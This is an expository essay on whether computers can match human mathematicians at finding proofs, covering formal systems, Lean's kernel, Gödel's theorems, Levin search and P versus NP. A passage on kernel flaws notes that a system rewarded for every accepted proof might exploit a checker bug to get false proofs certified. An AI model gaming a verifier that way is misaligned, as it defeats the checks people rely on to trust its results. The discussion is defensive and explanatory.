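# Whether bounded computers can match human mathematicians at finding proofs

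## What a formal proof is, and what checking one means

Mathematicians settle a question by proving the answer, arguing step by step from statements they already accept. Around the turn of the twentieth century, logicians worked out how to write such arguments in a notation so explicit that a person or a machine can check them without understanding the subject. This also gives a computer a simple way to find proofs. It can generate every possible text in order of length, test whether each one is a proof, and print the last statement of every text that passes. With unlimited time, it would print every theorem that follows from its axioms, including those that took people centuries to prove.

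For most of their history, real computers, which have limited time, memory and money, could not match human mathematicians at finding proofs. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Dean and Naibo's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024) compares that prediction with the 1973 verdict of the British mathematician James Lighthill, who wrote that the growing number of combinations to try had quickly cancelled out the gains from faster machines. As late as 2019, the logician Jeremy Avigad's *Automated reasoning for the working mathematician* described the uses of automated reasoning in mathematical discovery as "few and far between". Meanwhile people, who take a handful of logical steps while a computer takes billions, went on finding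 deep theorems. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems began to settle open problems in large numbers. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* reports that in early 2026 a 23-year-old used ChatGPT and proof-checking software to solve a 60-year-old problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős in just over 80 minutes of computing time. How much of the old gap remains depends on what counts as a proof and what it means to find one.

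### Formal systems, proofs and theorems

A formal system consists of a fixed language, a list of axioms (statements accepted without proof) and rules of inference for deriving new statements from earlier ones. A machine must be able to tell whether a string of symbols is a statement of the language, whether a statement is an axiom, and whether a rule applies. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, and the last statement in the list is called a theorem.

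Here is a very small system. Its language has the letters p, q, r and so on, brackets, and an arrow for "if … then". It has two patterns for axioms, and one may put any statements at all in place of A, B and C:

- Pattern K: A → (B → A)
- Pattern S: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

K amounts to this: if A holds, then A still holds on any further assumption B. S lets one combine two things that both depend on A. The only rule is that from A → B and A one may write down B. In this system the statement p → p ("if p, then p") is not an axiom, so it needs a proof:

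1. (p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)). Pattern S, with p for A, p → p for B, and p for C.
2. p → ((p → p) → p). Pattern K, with p for A and p → p for B.
3. (p → (p → p)) → (p → p). The rule, from lines 1 and 2.
4. p → (p → p). Pattern K, with p for both A and B.
5. p → p. The rule, from lines 3 and 4.

The proof of "if it is raining, it is raining" takes five lines because a formal proof leaves nothing to the reader. Systems that can express real mathematics are richer, but a proof in them is the same sort of object. Dean and Naibo's standard case is ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, with first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". They judge this more than enough for the core of contemporary mathematics. Lean, the software that most mathematicians now use for formal proofs, rests on a different foundation called dependent type theory, with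 three standard axioms added.

### What an ordinary proof leaves out

Almost nobody writes proofs formally. For example, the usual proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction starts by supposing that it equals a/b in lowest terms, so that a and b have no common factor. Squaring gives a² = 2b², so a² is even, and therefore a is even. Writing a = 2c gives 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b is even as well. Then a and b share the factor 2, which contradicts the choice of lowest terms.

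Any mathematician would accept this argument, but it leaves out some steps. The phrase "in lowest terms" relies on a small theorem, that every fraction equals one whose top and bottom have no common factor. Schoolchildren learn to cancel until they can cancel no further, but a formal proof also has to establish that the cancelling ends, for instance because the top and bottom are positive whole numbers that shrink each time. The step from "a² is even" to "a is even" also leaves something out. Dean and Naibo, who take the example from the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk, describe formalization, turning an ordinary proof into a formal one, as decompression. They take the metaphor from Avigad, who wrote that "an informal proof is a form of data compression".

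Readers who know the field usually fill in the omitted steps correctly, but not always, and sometimes even the proof's author is unsure. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, spent much of 2019 on a single theorem and still had "small lingering doubts" about the proof. According to Lean (2026), he challenged others to formalize it in 2020, and a team under Johan Commelin confirmed it with only minor corrections. AI has made the problem more pressing because it produces proofs faster than people can read them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI has since retracted three over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

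The claim that every sound ordinary proof can be expanded into a formal one is a well-tested assumption. The web page *Formalizing 100 Theorems* tracks a hundred well-known results, all of which people have now formalized in at least one system. The irrationality of the square root of 2 has a formal proof in all thirteen systems on the page. Most theorems on the list are fairly elementary. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives harder examples: the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, and Fermat's Last Theorem.

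Finding a proof can mean thinking of an argument that convinces experts and then writing it out in a formal system. Dean and Naibo concede that writing it out can be arduous, but hold that thinking of the argument is typically much harder because it sometimes takes a new idea, while the rest takes patience. They also observed in 2024 that automated methods searched directly for a formal proof, or for a finite object that could be converted into one, so computers faced both difficulties at once. This is no longer generally true, as more than half of OpenAI's October papers had no formal proof attached.

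### Why checking is easy and finding is not

To check the five-line proof above, a machine goes through it once from top to bottom. It compares each axiom line with a pattern, and at each use of the rule it looks back at two earlier lines. Checking requires no insight or choices, and the work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

Suppose the machine has only the last line, p → p, and must find the other four. Line 1 needs p → p in place of B, and no rule of the system points to that choice. A program that tries substitutions blindly needs a limit on how complicated they may be. If it allows only p and p → p, there are 12 possible axiom lines, 4 from K and 8 from S. If it allows every statement made from p with up to three arrows, there are 810, and with up to five arrows there are 278,850. The proof uses three axiom lines, which can be picked in order in 1,728 ways in the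 smallest case, about 530 million in the middle one and about 20 million billion in the largest. The program has no way to determine beforehand that the smallest case is enough.

A program that searched more sensibly, by working backwards from the goal, would find this particular proof quickly, and much of the history of the field consists of better ways to search. But finding a proof remains harder than checking one, because each further step multiplies the possibilities to search and adds only one line to check.

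### Proof assistants, kernels and libraries

A proof assistant is software in which people, and now AI systems, write proofs that a computer can check. Examples include Lean, which dates from 2013, and the older Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). Users rarely write out every step, and instead give commands, called tactics, that work out the steps for them. To prove that "p and q" implies "q and p", for example, a Lean user can split the goal into its two halves and supply each by hand, or type "grind", which starts an automatic search. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* shows both versions. Either way, the result is a complete proof in Lean's formal system, which then goes to the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions of Lean's logic and check them. Lean's reference manual explains that a bug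 in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including tactics and language models, as "untrusted search". Once the kernel has accepted a proof, it therefore doesn't matter whether the proof came from a lucky guess or from a model that is wrong nine times in ten.

The third component is the library, which contains definitions and theorems that the kernel has already accepted and new proofs can cite. Lean's library, Mathlib, held more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors by June 2026. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, considers its size the main reason to use Lean.

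Mathlib also shows how quickly a computer can check proofs that took hundreds of people years to write. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares programs for checking Lean proofs, runs each of them on the entire library, a file of 5.9 gigabytes and 112 million lines. Lean's official checker takes 34 minutes of computing time, and the fastest independent one takes 63 seconds.

"One pass through the text" simplifies a little. Mathematics and Computation's *Formal proofs are not just deduction steps* (2016) warns against confusing the logician's list of deductions with what proof assistants handle. In Lean and Rocq the kernel also calculates. It accepts 2 + 2 = 4 because it evaluates both sides and gets the same result, with no list of steps in between. A short proof can therefore require a long calculation. The Arena includes a 111-kilobyte test file that takes the official checker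 14 seconds, hundreds of times longer per byte than Mathlib. The fastest checker takes about a millisecond on the same file, so the delay there comes from the official checker rather than the proof.

A kernel's small size makes it easier to trust, though small programs still have bugs. The mathematician Floris van Doorn, in a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), guessed that Lean's kernel has about 20,000 lines of code and independent checkers have 6,000 to 8,000. Release notes from Lean (2026), dated July 28, describe a flaw, fixed in that release, that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this flaw, but it had a different one, which its maintainers had also just fixed. Using many checkers helps because they can have different bugs, and the Arena now tests about three dozen on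 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. An honest user is unlikely to hit such a bug, but a system that earns a reward for every accepted proof might, so Xena advises running further tests on Lean code that an AI has written.

A more ordinary danger lies in the statement. The kernel establishes that a proof proves the formal statement at its head, and whether that statement means what its author intended is a separate matter, as Lean's own guide to validating proofs stresses. Avigad has a good story about this. In the early 2000s he and two students formalized the law of quadratic reciprocity, a classic theorem about prime numbers, in Isabelle. They later found that the library's definition of "prime" was wrong, so wrong that no integer satisfied it. Every step of their proof was valid, and the theorem was about nothing. (The proof survived once they had corrected the definition.)

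### What "matching" human mathematicians could mean

By the standard of eventual provability, a computer matches people if it would eventually prove every theorem they can prove. A machine that lists all proofs meets this standard if ordinary proofs can be formalized and if people and the machine work from the same axioms. Logicians knew this before anyone had built an electronic computer. The standard covers only statements that have a proof. On a statement without one, the machine may run forever, and no better program can remove this problem in general.

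A much more demanding standard requires a computer to find proofs of similar difficulty to those people find, using similar amounts of time, computation or money. The difference in resources used is the efficiency gap. Most of computers' past failures were failures to meet this standard. The comparison also depends on which statements are considered. The hardest statement of a given length may be hopeless for people and machines alike, while the questions mathematicians actually ask could be much easier, or harder, than an arbitrary sentence of the formal language. Dean and Naibo consider that possibility a serious issue for their own argument that finding proofs is inherently hard.

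Finally, one can ask a computer to do all of a mathematician's work. Proving given statements is central to that work, but mathematicians also calculate, check one another's proofs, make conjectures, invent definitions and decide what is worth proving. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who has edited a mathematics journal, points out in the Simons Foundation article that journals judge whether a paper is both correct and interesting, and that Lean helps only with correctness. For example, Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, though the result is not interesting. He is right about Lean, but his conclusion that AI will not replace mathematicians soon needs more argument. A kernel cannot judge what is interesting, but a language model trained on the mathematical literature might be able to, and we can only find out how well by testing it.

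The following sections take up eventual provability first, then cost, and then the rest of a mathematician's work.

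## What unlimited proof search could and could not find

The listing procedure from the start of the previous section requires no mathematical ability. To prove a target statement, the machine writes out texts in order of length, checks each one, and stops at the first proof whose last line is the target. If the target has a proof, that proof is a finite text somewhere in the list, so the machine finds a proof after finitely many steps.

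This search would take far too long to be practical. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10^2,000 texts of 1,000 symbols, which is about half a page. A machine that had tested a billion billion texts every second since the Big Bang, in order of length, would still be working through the texts of 18 symbols. The five-line proof of "if p, then p" in the previous section is 71 symbols long, counting line breaks. Even with an alphabet of only the five symbols in that proof, about 10^49 shorter texts come before it, and the same machine would need more than 10^23 years to reach it. A less wasteful program would generate only valid proofs, but their number also grows exponentially with length.

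Mathematicians do not find proofs by unlimited search. The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, called the idea that they do "ridiculous". He attributed their success to heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, which build on what they already know.

### The hope for a method that always answers

The listing procedure can only confirm theorems. In the 1920s some mathematicians hoped for a method that would take any statement and answer yes or no. David Hilbert, the most influential of them, held that the solution to any mathematical question "must follow by a finite number of purely logical processes". The IMA's *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (2026) traces this belief to his work on axioms. If he had been right about a particular formal system, every statement in it or its negation would have had a proof. Listing would then have been enough,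 because a search for both proofs at once would eventually have found one.

The Cambridge number theorist G. H. Hardy did not share the hope. In a 1929 passage that Dean and Naibo quote at the start of their paper, he wrote that if there were a finite system of rules for telling whether any given formula has a proof, "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". He added that there was of course no such system, and that this was very fortunate.

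Hardy was right that no such method exists, though nobody could prove it in 1929. His other claim, that a method would put mathematicians out of work, is doubtful, because a method can be correct but far too slow to use. Geometers kept working after the logician Alfred Tarski published a method in 1948 that decides every statement in a formal version of Euclidean geometry.

### What Gödel proved

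In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that Hilbert's hope fails for any formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states that if such a system is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation), its language contains statements that the system neither proves nor refutes.

Gödel's proof assigns a number to every text, so that claims about proofs become claims about whole numbers. For a system F, Gödel constructed an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. Suppose F did prove G. F has enough arithmetic to verify that proof, so F also proves that G has a proof. But that is the negation of G, so F is inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true. To show that F doesn't refute G either, Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than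 consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for the stronger assumption in 1936 by using a more complicated sentence.

Gödel also showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. F can carry out the reasoning in the last paragraph, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved that F is consistent, it would prove G, which it can't.

Unprovability is always relative to a system, so Gödel did not find truths that nobody can ever prove, though people often think he did. Adding G to F as a new axiom gives a system that proves G in one line. That system has an unprovable sentence of its own, which can be added in turn, and so on without end.

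The sentences that Gödel's method produces are enormous and uninteresting in themselves, but some questions that mathematicians do ask also cannot be settled within particular systems. One example involves sequences that start with any whole number, written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written that way too. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the second replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it gives 4, 26, 41, 60 and keeps growing for an astronomically long time. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, is too weak to prove Goodstein's theorem.

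A machine listing proofs from Peano arithmetic would therefore search forever for a theorem that a person proved, while one using the set-theory axioms ZFC would eventually find it. The difference comes from the axioms, and people and machines can use the same ones. ZFC also leaves some questions unsettled. The best known is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Paul Cohen completed the proof that ZFC doesn't settle it in 1963.

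### Why a failed search proves nothing

Gödel's theorem alone does not rule out a program that recognises when a statement has no proof and stops searching. Such programs exist for some incomplete systems. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently defined exactly what a mechanical method can compute, and logicians could use these definitions to show that no such program exists for any consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic.

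The argument resembles Gödel's. Suppose a program D always answered correctly whether F proves a given statement. F can reproduce any finite calculation, so F can prove what D answers in each case. One can build a sentence H that is true exactly when D answers "no" on H.

- If D answers "yes", then F proves H. But F also proves that D answers "yes", which refutes H, so F is inconsistent.
- If D answers "no", then F proves that D answers "no", which amounts to proving H. So D's answer was wrong.

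Either way there is a contradiction, so D can't exist. Provability in F is semi-decidable, meaning that a machine can eventually confirm every theorem but may run forever on a statement that isn't one. Dean and Naibo start from this fact to argue that finding proofs is inherently hard.

Suppose a machine has checked every text up to a million symbols without finding a proof of some statement. The shortest proof may be longer than that, the statement may be false, or the axioms may neither prove nor refute it. For any computable formula that predicts a maximum proof length from a statement's length, however fast it grows, some theorems have only longer proofs. Otherwise, a machine could decide whether any given statement is provable by searching up to the predicted length and answering "no" if it found nothing, and Church and Turing showed that no general method can decide this.

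The same asymmetry appears in very elementary questions. "The equation x² + y² = 2 has a solution in whole numbers, positive or negative" is an existence statement, meaning that it claims some finite object, here a pair of numbers, has a property that one can check. If an existence statement is true, trying candidates one by one will confirm it, and here x = 1, y = 1 works. For x² + y² = 3, the same search runs forever without proving that there is no solution. A person can prove it by noticing that neither number can be larger than 1 in size, then checking that none of the nine remaining pairs works. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved that no general method can tell which equations of this kind (with any number of variables) have whole-number solutions.

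### Levin's universal search

The listing procedure spends almost all its time on nonsense. It also reaches short proofs first, even when a much longer proof would be easier to find. A very simple program might produce a long, repetitive proof in a second. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a method that runs programs instead of writing out texts.

The machine runs every possible program side by side, giving a program of k bits 1/2^k of its time. The programs are written in a code where no program is the beginning of another, so the shares never add up to more than 1. Whenever a program prints a text, the machine checks whether it is a proof of the target. A program that never prints a proof of the target only wastes its share of the time.

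*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives a version of Levin search with a short proof of its running time. The machine works in rounds of 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on, and in a round of T steps a k-bit program gets T/2^k of them. Suppose a k-bit program would find a proof in t steps, including the time to check it. It succeeds no later than the first round where T/2^k is at least t, when T is about 2^k × t. The earlier rounds together take less time than this one, so the whole search takes 2^k times as long as the program would alone, give or take a small factor.

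If a program of k bits could find proofs the way a mathematician does, Levin's search would find every proof that the mathematician finds, with a slowdown of about 2^k. This holds even if nobody knows which program that is, so the guarantee also covers methods that nobody has thought of yet.

The slowdown depends on k. To match a method that takes one second and fits in 20 bits, the search needs about 12 days. At 40 bits it needs about 35,000 years. At 1,000 bits, which is 125 characters or one long sentence, it needs about 10^301 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. A mathematician's method is very unlikely to fit in 125 characters.

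The guarantee is still a theorem, because 2^k does not depend on the problem. A fixed factor does not affect how running time grows as problems get larger, so by that measure Levin's search is as good as any method. The *Computational Complexity* blog post *Universal Search* (2003) uses this to give an algorithm for factoring numbers that is within a constant factor of the best possible, though the constant "could be quite large". Chedid attributes the method's limited practical use to this constant. In 2002 Marcus Hutter reduced the factor to 5 for a wide class of problems, but his method has a fixed start-up time that is exponential in the length of a certain formal proof.

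Reusing earlier solutions can make k smaller. Chedid credits Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of prediction, with observing in 1985 that people don't start from scratch on each new problem, and that machines shouldn't either. If earlier solutions are stored, a new program can refer to them, and every bit this saves halves the slowdown. Lean's library Mathlib has 270,000 theorems, so picking one takes about 18 bits. A program made of five such references would have 90 bits and a slowdown of about 10^27. If the five theorems were likely ones, and likely theorems had labels of only 5 bits, the slowdown would fall to about 30 million, but most of the problem is knowing which theorems are likely.

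Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so they must contain some efficient, general way of guessing. Levin concedes that this is "just a feeling", but he turns it into a precise open question, which is whether there is an algorithm for the hardest kind of search problem that no other algorithm can beat tenfold on any infinite set of cases.

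Human success shows that good methods exist, but not that they have short descriptions. A mathematician starts with an evolved brain, decades of training and a library, and Levin agrees that such achievements are collective. One can always make k small by designing a programming language in which a good method has a short name, but somebody still had to acquire the knowledge built into that language.

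### Whether people exceed every formal system

If people could see truths that no formal system proves, even unlimited search would fall short of them. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that they can:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions. One can write these down as rules and axioms, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system.
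2. If this system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it can't prove.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So for every machine there is something it can't do and a mind can, and no machine is a complete model of the mind.

A critic could add the Gödel sentence to the machine, but Lucas answered that this makes a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. Turing had already objected in 1950 that a person may outdo one machine while another machine is cleverer than the person. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, and that one difference is enough to show they are not, even if it concerns a question he called "niggling".

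The standard reply goes back to Hilary Putnam and targets step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The system also proves this conditional statement, so the person can outdo the system only by knowing that it is consistent. Most mathematicians would say they know this about a simple system such as Peano arithmetic. But the system in this argument would have to generate everything that human mathematicians can ever establish, and it is very implausible that anyone could look at such a system and tell that it is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide consensus that the argument fails.

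Lucas answered that people do contradict themselves, but that these are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them. He argued that an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, while people are not prepared to assert just anything. He also thought that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives the natural reply that having to assume something does not make it true. Lucas's defence is good evidence that people repair contradictions once they find them, but step 3 requires knowing that none remain. Lucas admits that early, intuitive set theory seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent.

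Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that a person might be a machine but be unable to find out which one, and so be unable to write down the relevant Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley's shorter objection was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and gave a new version in 1994, which goes as follows. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, even though, if I am F, F′ captures everything I can know. This is a contradiction, so there is no such F.

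The philosopher David Chalmers thought the weakest point in Penrose's argument was the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound, and he tried to show that this claim alone leads to a contradiction. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, pointed out that Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879 and it took eleven years for anyone to show that it was wrong. Penrose replied that correctable slips don't matter, because his argument concerns only what mathematicians hold to be "unassailably" true, but McDermott found this too vague. Feferman, like Penrose, found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction. He also listed a series of technical errors in Penrose's book, though he judged that they were not enough by themselves to defeat the argument.

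Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would explain little of why computers lagged behind mathematicians. A machine that lists every proof from ZFC would eventually find almost all the theorems that computers failed to find in the twentieth century. Their argument concerns statements such as "ZFC is consistent", which people can supposedly see to be true but the machine cannot prove, and anyone who believes that statement can add it as an axiom.

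### Gödel on minds and machines

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are equations in whole numbers whose solvability no human could ever settle. He considered this mathematically established, but accepted that his theorems don't decide between the two. He believed the mind was superior, because he thought human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. That is a philosophical conviction, and it seems quite possible that there are hard questions humans can't answer. Feferman quotes a more basic doubt from the logician George Boolos, who thought it was far from obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine.

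Gödel also tried to describe what the mind does that a machine might not. According to Sieg's *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (2020), he pointed in 1972 to how set theorists keep formulating stronger axioms about infinity as they come to understand the concept of a set better. He admitted that nobody could yet state this as a well-defined procedure. Turing also thought that getting beyond a formal system takes a step the system doesn't supply, but he wanted to find out what people do when they take that step and copy it in machines.

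In 1939 Turing distinguished ingenuity, which is choosing steps that will help to prove a particular statement, from intuition, which is recognising that a rule or axiom is right. A machine with unlimited time needs no ingenuity, because it tries every step. But extra time gives it no new axioms, and if its axioms can neither prove nor refute a statement, it will search forever. Mathematicians do sometimes adopt new axioms, as set theorists have, but they have proved nearly all their theorems without doing so. Their advantage over computers was therefore mostly ingenuity, which is valuable because it saves time. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel asked how much time any method could save when the length of the proof is limited.

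## Finding proofs of limited length

Gödel's letter to von Neumann of 20 March 1956 came to light around 1989. Urquhart (2010) writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory* that the question Gödel posed in it can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP, now the best-known open problem in computer science.

No method can determine for every statement whether it has a proof, but Gödel asked only about proofs of a given length. A machine can always settle that by trying every text of that length, so the question is how long the best machine needs.

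### Gödel's question

*Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (1956) considers a machine that takes a formula F of first-order logic and a number n, and decides whether F has a proof of n symbols. In the letter, ψ(F,n) is the number of steps the machine takes, and φ(n) is the largest value of ψ(F,n) over all formulas F, which is the worst case at length n. A largest value exists because a formula with more than n symbols can't be the last line of such a proof, so the machine can reject it without reading the rest. Gödel asks how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine.

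First-order logic has no axioms about numbers or sets, but this doesn't narrow the question much, because set theory has a version with finitely many axioms. F can then be the formula "if these axioms hold, then so does this theorem".

Gödel stated without proof that φ(n) ≥ k·n for some constant k. The logician Sam Buss published a proof in 1995, as he mentions in a comment under another translation, *The Gödel Letter*. It uses the same kind of argument as the one about the sentence H in the previous section. Suppose a machine M always needed far fewer than n steps. One can write a formula F that describes how M works and states that M answers "no" when given F and n.

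- If M answers "no", then writing out M's few steps proves F. With care, this takes a fixed number of symbols per step, so the proof fits within n symbols and M's answer was wrong.
- If M answers "yes", then F is false, and a false formula has no proof, so M was wrong again.

M can avoid this only by taking so many steps that writing them out requires more than n symbols, so the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to n.

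This is a very weak limit, because trying every text takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Gödel thought it "entirely possible" that the true growth was close to his lower bound. If φ(n) grew like k·n or k·n², he wrote, machines could take over "the intellectual work of the mathematician on yes-or-no questions", apart from formulating the axioms. A mathematician would choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, "there would be no point in thinking further about the problem".

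Gödel's optimism rested on other problems where a clever method had replaced trial and error. One of them is whether any whole number has a square that leaves remainder 3 when divided by the prime 1,000,003. Trial and error would mean testing 500,001 numbers. The law of quadratic reciprocity relates this to a simpler question with the primes swapped, which is whether any square leaves the same remainder as 1,000,003 when divided by 3. One does, because 1,000,003 leaves remainder 1, and 1 is a square. Since both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, the two questions have opposite answers, so no such number exists. This method takes only two small divisions. Gödel also wondered whether there was a clever way to test if a number is prime. In 2004, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a method whose running time grows only as a power of the number of digits.

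The table shows how long a machine doing a billion steps per second would take to do n², n^10 or 2^n steps.

| Length of proof, n | n² steps | n^10 steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 symbols | 4 millionths of a second | 19 years | 37 years |
| 100 symbols | 10 millionths of a second | 3,200 years | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000,000 symbols | 17 minutes | 3 × 10^43 years | 3 × 10^301,013 years |

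A million symbols is a useful length for a proof, enough to hold about 45 typical theorems from Lean's library Mathlib, whose file has about 22,000 bytes per theorem. If finding a proof of length n took n² steps, a machine twice as fast could handle proofs 41% longer in the same time, but only one symbol longer if it took 2^n steps.

### Why the question is P versus NP

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows as some power of the input length n, such as n² or n^10. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in such a time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same.

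Gödel's problem is in NP because a proof of n symbols is quick to check. (For this to be right, the input has to contain n as a row of n marks. Otherwise the number "1,000,000" would take only seven digits, and the proof would be vastly longer than the input.)

It is also NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. To see why, take a logical puzzle that asks whether one can make a statement true by choosing which of its letters are true. An example is "(p or q) and not p". Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem, or SAT. One can turn the puzzle into a formula of first-order logic:

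*If a is red and b is not red, then there are x and y such that (x is red or y is red) and x is not red.*

This has a short proof, which takes b for x and a for y and checks the result. That choice solves the puzzle by making p false and q true. The translation works for any such puzzle. If the puzzle has a solution, the formula has a proof whose length is at most a modest power of the puzzle's length. If it has none, the formula is false when a and b are the only objects, so it has no proof. A machine that quickly found short proofs, even just of theorems like these, would therefore solve every such puzzle. Stephen Cook's 1971 paper *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* showed how to translate every problem in NP into a puzzle of this kind.

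So φ(n) grows no faster than some power of n if P = NP, and outgrows every power of n if P ≠ NP.

### What P = NP would give a mathematician

In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) recalls a joke from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems. The joke was that anyone who proved P = NP would collect seven million dollars, because they could use the result to solve the other six.

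In theory, a fast machine for Gödel's problem could be used to find a proof, even though it answers only "yes" or "no". A user would ask whether some proof of n symbols begins with "a", then with "b", and so on, until the answer is "yes". The user would keep that symbol and repeat the process for the next position. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, this takes at most 100 questions per position, and each question is in NP.

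Even if P = NP, finding proofs could take too long in practice. Gödel hoped for k·n or k·n² steps, but P = NP would guarantee only some power of n. With n^10 steps, the machine in the table would need 3,200 years to find a proof of 100 symbols. The constant could be just as bad. If P = NP, Levin's universal search from the previous section already finds every proof in a time that grows as a power of the proof's length, but its constant makes it useless.

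An extreme example of a theoretical speed-up with no practical effect appeared in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that for 3-SAT, a version of the puzzle above in which each condition joins three letters with "or", the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of letters. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, refuted it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of letters. An internal Claude model had found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI published a similar result at about the same time. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method is still exhaustive search on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131,071 letters and conditions. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat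 the methods people already use.

Refuting this hypothesis would be a much weaker result than proving P = NP, since a running time can be less than exponential and still outgrow every power of n. But a proof of P = NP might not give a practical algorithm either. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who says that such a proof would make almost all cryptography "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice". Open problems in mathematics would likewise become solvable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

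Even a fast, practical method would find a proof only if one existed within the chosen length. Someone would still have to choose the questions and, as Gödel noted, the axioms.

A proof that P ≠ NP would apply to people as well as computers, provided that a computer can simulate a person's reasoning without an exponential slowdown, an assumption most scientists would accept. But P versus NP concerns how the time needed to find proofs grows over infinitely many statements. No answer to it rules out quickly finding a proof of one statement, or of every statement that mathematicians will ask about this century. Fortnow now wonders what P = NP would add, apart from breaking codes, given that AI systems already find proofs without it.

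### Whether the question is still open

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) discussed the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, but mentioned no solution to P versus NP.

Most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) had lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved. He raised it to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved, on 23 November, that VP ≠ VNP. This is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for that problem since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, which is calculated from a square grid of numbers by choosing one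 entry from each row and column, multiplying them, and adding up the products for every possible choice. The proofs show that no method built only from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of operations that grows as a power of the grid's size.

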